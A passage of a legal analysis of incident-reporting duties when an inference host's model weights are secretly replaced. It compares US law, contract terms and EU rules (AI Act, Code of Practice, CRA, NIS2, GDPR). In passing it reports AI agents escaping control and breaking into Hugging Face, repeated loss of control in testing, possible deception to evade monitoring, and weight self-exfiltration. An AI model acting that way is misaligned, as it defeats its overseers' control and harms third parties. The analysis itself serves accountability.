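The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. A host that advertises DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and serves an abliterated copy is making a false statement about its product, and the FTC doesn't need to show that the host knew. But the agency would have little reason to pursue a host that was the victim and promptly told its customers. Silence after the discovery is harder to defend, because customers who relied on the model's refusals won't know to review its answers.

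California's Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements, and the state relies on it in its suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each misled customer as one violation, a host that misled 1,000 customers could owe $2.5 million.

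The California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI concerns a break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents, not altered weights. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how safely it tested its models, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

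The state alleges that, during the investigation that preceded the suit, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint dismisses the company's answers to subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The suit may show what a state can find out once it knows about an incident, but it does not directly test SB 53's 15-day rule, which requires companies to report incidents without being asked.

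SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The clauses on weights and loss of control apply only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody has reported a death or injury, so they probably did not apply. The clause on deceptive models might have applied if the agents had deceived OpenAI to avoid its monitoring and this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. If so, it could not have reported the break-in before then.

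### Notice by contract

A contract can require notice where no statute does, but standard terms often cover only personal data. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Agreement* (2026) requires the router to notify customers within 72 hours of learning that personal data has been accidentally or unlawfully destroyed, lost, altered or disclosed, or accessed without authorisation. This covers incidents at OpenRouter and at its subprocessors, the companies that handle the data on its behalf, which appear to include inference hosts.

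"Alteration" here refers to the data, not the model, so replacing the weights alone would not trigger the clause. A customer who had asked the endpoint to update a patient's record might argue that the substitute model altered personal data by making an error, but the genuine model makes such errors too. A more promising argument would be that an intruder with administrative access had access to the prompts, if there was evidence of this.

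The 72 hours also start when OpenRouter becomes aware of the incident. If a host waited nine days before telling OpenRouter, customers might not hear until the twelfth day, and OpenRouter would still have met its deadline. The agreement makes OpenRouter liable for its subprocessors' failures as if they were its own, within the limits set by its main terms. This liability covers only the duties in the agreement, which concern personal data. OpenRouter probably did more than this clause required when it emailed customers about the replacement at Prime Intellect.

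A customer who depends on a model's refusals or medical advice needs a contract clause that requires notice of any confirmed unauthorised change to the weights, prompt, template, tokenizer or engine, whether or not personal data is involved. The notice period would begin when the host discovers the change, and the notice would have to include the change's start and end times and a way to identify the affected requests. A router can offer this only if its own contracts with hosts contain the same promise. Large customers may be able to negotiate such terms, but small developers usually have to accept the standard ones.

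### Whether the duties should be wider

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Voluntary disclosure hasn't made up for this. According to a Reuters report published by Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI companies have often disclosed incidents with escaped agents weeks or months late, sometimes only after outside researchers had found them.

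The condition of death or injury also excludes the cases from which other companies could learn with the least harm. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the three hosts in Dragos's study. If the first host had discovered the intrusion and reported it to a public office, the office could have warned the second. Customers have an even more direct interest in being told, because they can check the answers they received only if they know that something was wrong. They don't learn this from a confidential report to a state agency.

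Opponents worry mainly about cost and conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a debate on 1 December that differing state requirements burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This objection has some force for inference hosts, many of which are young companies, and SB 53's findings mention the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. CCIA has also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI, and it covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of notifying customers that a model was replaced.

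Such objections have helped to stop one bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it. Like the laws in California and New York, it would have applied to developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and not to hosts.

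A wide reporting duty also faces practical objections. If hosts had to report every unexplained change in a model's behaviour, most reports would be about software bugs and rounding differences. A public notice sent too early could warn an intruder who is still in the system. And if the duty starts only when a company discovers a change, a careless company has a reason not to look for one.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. If a host confirmed that a model had been replaced without authorisation, it would have to contain the change and then tell its customers when the replacement started and ended. This would be easy to follow, since a host already has contact details for its direct customers, and it would exclude bugs and unconfirmed alarms. Hosts would still have an incentive not to look for changes, because a host that never compares a hash or tests an endpoint would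 have nothing to report. To fix that, the rule would also have to require regular integrity checks.

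## Reporting duties in the European Union

In the European Union, a company may have to report altered weights even if nobody has been hurt and no data has leaked. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require such a report. Like those two laws, the EU's AI Act places most of its incident duties on developers. But the EU's general cybersecurity law also covers many inference hosts, and it sometimes requires them to tell their customers about incidents.

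### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, changed several of these dates and took effect on 27 July 2026. It did not postpone Article 55, the provision most relevant to a developer whose model weights have been altered without authorisation.

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Its drafters also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within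 a few years.

These developers must record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to the article text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. They must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

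The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition is wider than SB 53's clause on weights. If altered weights caused serious damage to property without hurting anyone, the developer would probably have to report it in the EU but often not in California. The EU definition still doesn't cover an alteration that has done no such harm.

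### High-risk systems

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must have ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoning training data. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and some AI in medical devices, but a general-purpose endpoint is not automatically high-risk. An employee who edits a system prompt without approval is arguably not a third party, so the article may not cover a case like the one at xAI in May 2025.

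The omnibus postponed Article 15 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for the most serious ones. Providers normally report to a national authority. Since the omnibus, they report to the AI Office if it supervises the system, as it does for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the article probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

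The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover reports under Article 55. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that an incident or malfunction may include a significant drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour. A model that suddenly stops refusing harmful requests would fit that description, but the provider would have to report it only if it led to one of the serious harms. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that interference with fundamental rights is reportable only if it is significant and on a large scale.

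Two other postponed provisions could eventually help customers learn of an alteration. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system no longer complies with the Act must correct it and inform the businesses that use it, even if no one has been harmed. Under the amended Article 25, the provider and the supplier of its AI model must agree in writing on the information the provider needs to comply. A company that sells hiring software could use this agreement to require its inference host to report any replacement of the model.

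### The Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter gives developers a way to show that they comply with Article 55. Its reporting deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, and apply even if the developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm.

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
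| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The first report must give the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It must also describe the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. While the incident is unresolved, the developer must update the report at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of the incident's resolution, the developer must submit a final report that adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model outputs that contributed to the incident and the inputs that produced them. A developer that logs no requests would find this analysis hard to produce. The chapter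 addresses this problem in general terms, through provisions that call for developers to collect relevant information before an incident occurs and to keep their records for at least five years.

The chapter doesn't define a serious cybersecurity breach, but its examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of weights. Its glossary defines exfiltration unusually widely, as "access or transfer" of weights from their secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. An intruder who overwrites stored weights has accessed them, even without copying anything. If the intruder changes only the copy in GPU memory, as Eclypsium did in its demonstration, that copy may not count as being in "secure storage", but the change is probably still a cyberattack.

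There are two arguments against this reading. The stronger one is that the chapter gives priority to the AI Act's own definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a developer could argue that the five-day rule goes further than the law requires. The AI Office would probably still expect a company that has signed the Code to follow the rule. The other argument is that the deadlines apply when the model's involvement "led to" a breach, whereas an intruder who alters weights attacks the model. This is fairly weak, because the model is also the target when an outsider steals its weights, which the chapter clearly covers.

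The chapter's security measures are mostly about theft. They include a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff and, "as appropriate", attested TEEs. The chapter includes a check of training data for signs of tampering but no similar check of deployed weights, such as comparing their hash with an approved value. The security commitment ends once a developer publishes the weights, and it doesn't cover any model less capable than an open-weight one.

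*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta said it would not sign (Euronews, 2025), and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list. Article 55 still applies to these last four companies if their models meet its conditions, but they have not accepted the Code's five-day deadline.

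### Enforcement so far

The AI Office can demand documents, test models and order corrections. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year.

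The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of them concerned model safety and security, including how developers monitor models after release. It dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday. The Commission has not named the companies that received the security requests, and nobody has reported a case about altered weights.

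The incidents of July 2026 gave a first indication of how reporting works in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission, before they told the public, that their models had broken into other companies' systems, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Commission officials described these briefings as voluntary. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law did require a report of the break-in at Hugging Face but may not cover future incidents. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and MLex (2026) reports a dispute over whether this covers a model that escapes from a test. The exemption would not apply if someone altered a model's weights while it was serving customers.

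A company that builds on another company's general-purpose model can now complain to the Commission if it suspects that the developer has broken Article 55. Employees and contractors can report anonymously. Either kind of report could reveal a concealed change, though companies can use the complaint process only against model developers, not hosts.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which include hardware and software. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. They must file an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's reporting platform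 sends each notice to the agency and to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT).

An incident is severe, even without a leak, if it harms or could harm the product's ability to protect the integrity of important data or functions (Mondaq, *Ready, respond, report*). The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where appropriate, all users (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*).

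It is less clear whether a hosted model is part of a product. Software that people only reach remotely through a browser is not a product, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. An endpoint that answers requests from other companies' programs is probably outside the CRA too, because the customer never receives a copy of the software. But remote processing counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it for one of its functions. So if a developer sells a phone app or coding tool that sends every request to the developer's own model, the model's servers are probably covered. If an independent app maker rents the model from a host, the answer is uncertain, because the app maker neither developed nor runs the model.

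The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover free, open-source software that nobody monetises, so it probably excludes many published weights. A company that sells an inference engine would have to report a flaw in it that attackers were exploiting, even if the attack took place on a customer's servers.

The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, not at the first suspicious sign. Under guidance that the Commission issued in July 2026, a manufacturer becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it a "reasonable degree of certainty", according to Mondaq's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The manufacturer must make that assessment immediately.

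### NIS2 and data protection law

NIS2, a 2022 directive, covers companies in important sectors, including cloud computing. It generally applies to a cloud provider with at least 50 employees, or with both turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. A host that rents out computing power on demand is almost certainly a cloud provider, and one that sells only access to models probably is too. A host from outside the EU that offers services there must appoint a representative in a member state.

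Cloud providers must report significant incidents on a schedule similar to the CRA's. A 2024 Commission regulation defines significant incidents for cloud providers to include a complete outage of more than 30 minutes and a suspected malicious act that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data related to the service. Weights are stored data that the service needs to work, so maliciously replacing them probably meets the second test even if the intruder reads nothing. Loading the wrong file by mistake would not meet it, but could still be significant if it affected enough customers or cost enough money.

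The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data. Under Article 33, the controller (the company that decides why and how such data is used) must report a breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A breach includes unauthorised access to personal data or unauthorised changes to it. A host that handles prompts for a business customer is usually a processor and must tell that customer about any breach without undue delay.

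The intruder's access to customers' prompts is a stronger ground for a report than the replacement of the weights, which doesn't usually alter personal data. One could argue otherwise, because the EU's data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so its weights may contain personal data. But it would be difficult to show that an abliterated copy put any particular person at risk by altering that data.

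The Commission has proposed limiting reports under Article 33 of the GDPR to breaches that pose a high risk and extending the deadline to 96 hours. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says that the proposed changes to the GDPR and NIS2 were still under negotiation after the AI amendments passed.

### The duties compared

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must customers be told? | Are altered weights alone enough? |
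|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (developers of the most capable models) | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | Probably under the Code, otherwise doubtful |
| AI Act, Article 73 (providers of high-risk systems) | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority or AI Office | Not under this article | No |
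| CRA (manufacturers) | Severe incident or actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report a month after the 72-hour notice, or 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability | National CSIRT and ENISA | Yes, affected users | Yes, if the model is part of a covered product |
| NIS2 (medium-sized and large cloud providers) | Significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report a month after the 72-hour notice | National CSIRT or other authority | Where appropriate, if the incident is likely to affect the service | Probably, if the change looks malicious |
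| GDPR, Article 33 (controllers) | Breach of personal data that may put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Affected individuals, if the risk is high | Usually not |

### A developer whose own weights were altered

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code discovers on 1 March that an intruder has altered the weights of its most capable model. The intruder copied nothing, and the developer knows of no injury. The Code requires a first report to the AI Office by 6 March. If the model runs behind the developer's own app, the CRA probably requires an early warning by 2 March and a notice to affected users. NIS2 may require a similar warning if the developer sells access to the model as a cloud service. The GDPR doesn't apply unless the intruder could reach personal data.

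If the developer learns on 10 April that the altered model's advice led to a user's death, it must report the death by 20 April under the Code. That is a week after New York's deadline and five days before California's, but neither state would have required a report about the weights in March.

For a developer that has not signed the Code and sells the model only through an endpoint, the duty to report in March is much less certain. The AI Act doesn't clearly require a report, and the CRA probably doesn't apply, so NIS2 is the most likely basis for the duty.

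### A host whose copy of an open model was replaced

The AI Act does little to address the replacement of a model at a host like Prime Intellect. Article 55 doesn't apply to the host, which didn't develop the model. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and abliteration takes far less. The original developer might have to report a resulting death if its model passed the Act's threshold for systemic risk, but the developer would first have to learn what had happened, and the Act doesn't require the host to report it to them.

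NIS2 is therefore the rule most likely to apply. Suppose a host in the EU with 60 employees had an incident on the same dates as Prime Intellect's and discovered it at 06:35 UTC on 10 November, when the replacement ended. Its early warning would be due by 06:35 on 11 November, its fuller notice by 06:35 on 13 November, and its final report about a month later. Because its customers had received answers from a different model for 53 hours, it would probably also have to tell them without undue delay; Prime Intellect took nine days to publish its advisory.

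If the host had 30 employees and €8 million in turnover, NIS2 would normally not apply. If the intruder also could not reach the prompts, none of the five rules in the table would clearly require a report. The customers would depend on their contracts, as in the United States.

Even a host covered by NIS2 has to inform only the recipients of its own service, so users who reach it through a routing service would depend on that service to pass on the warning.
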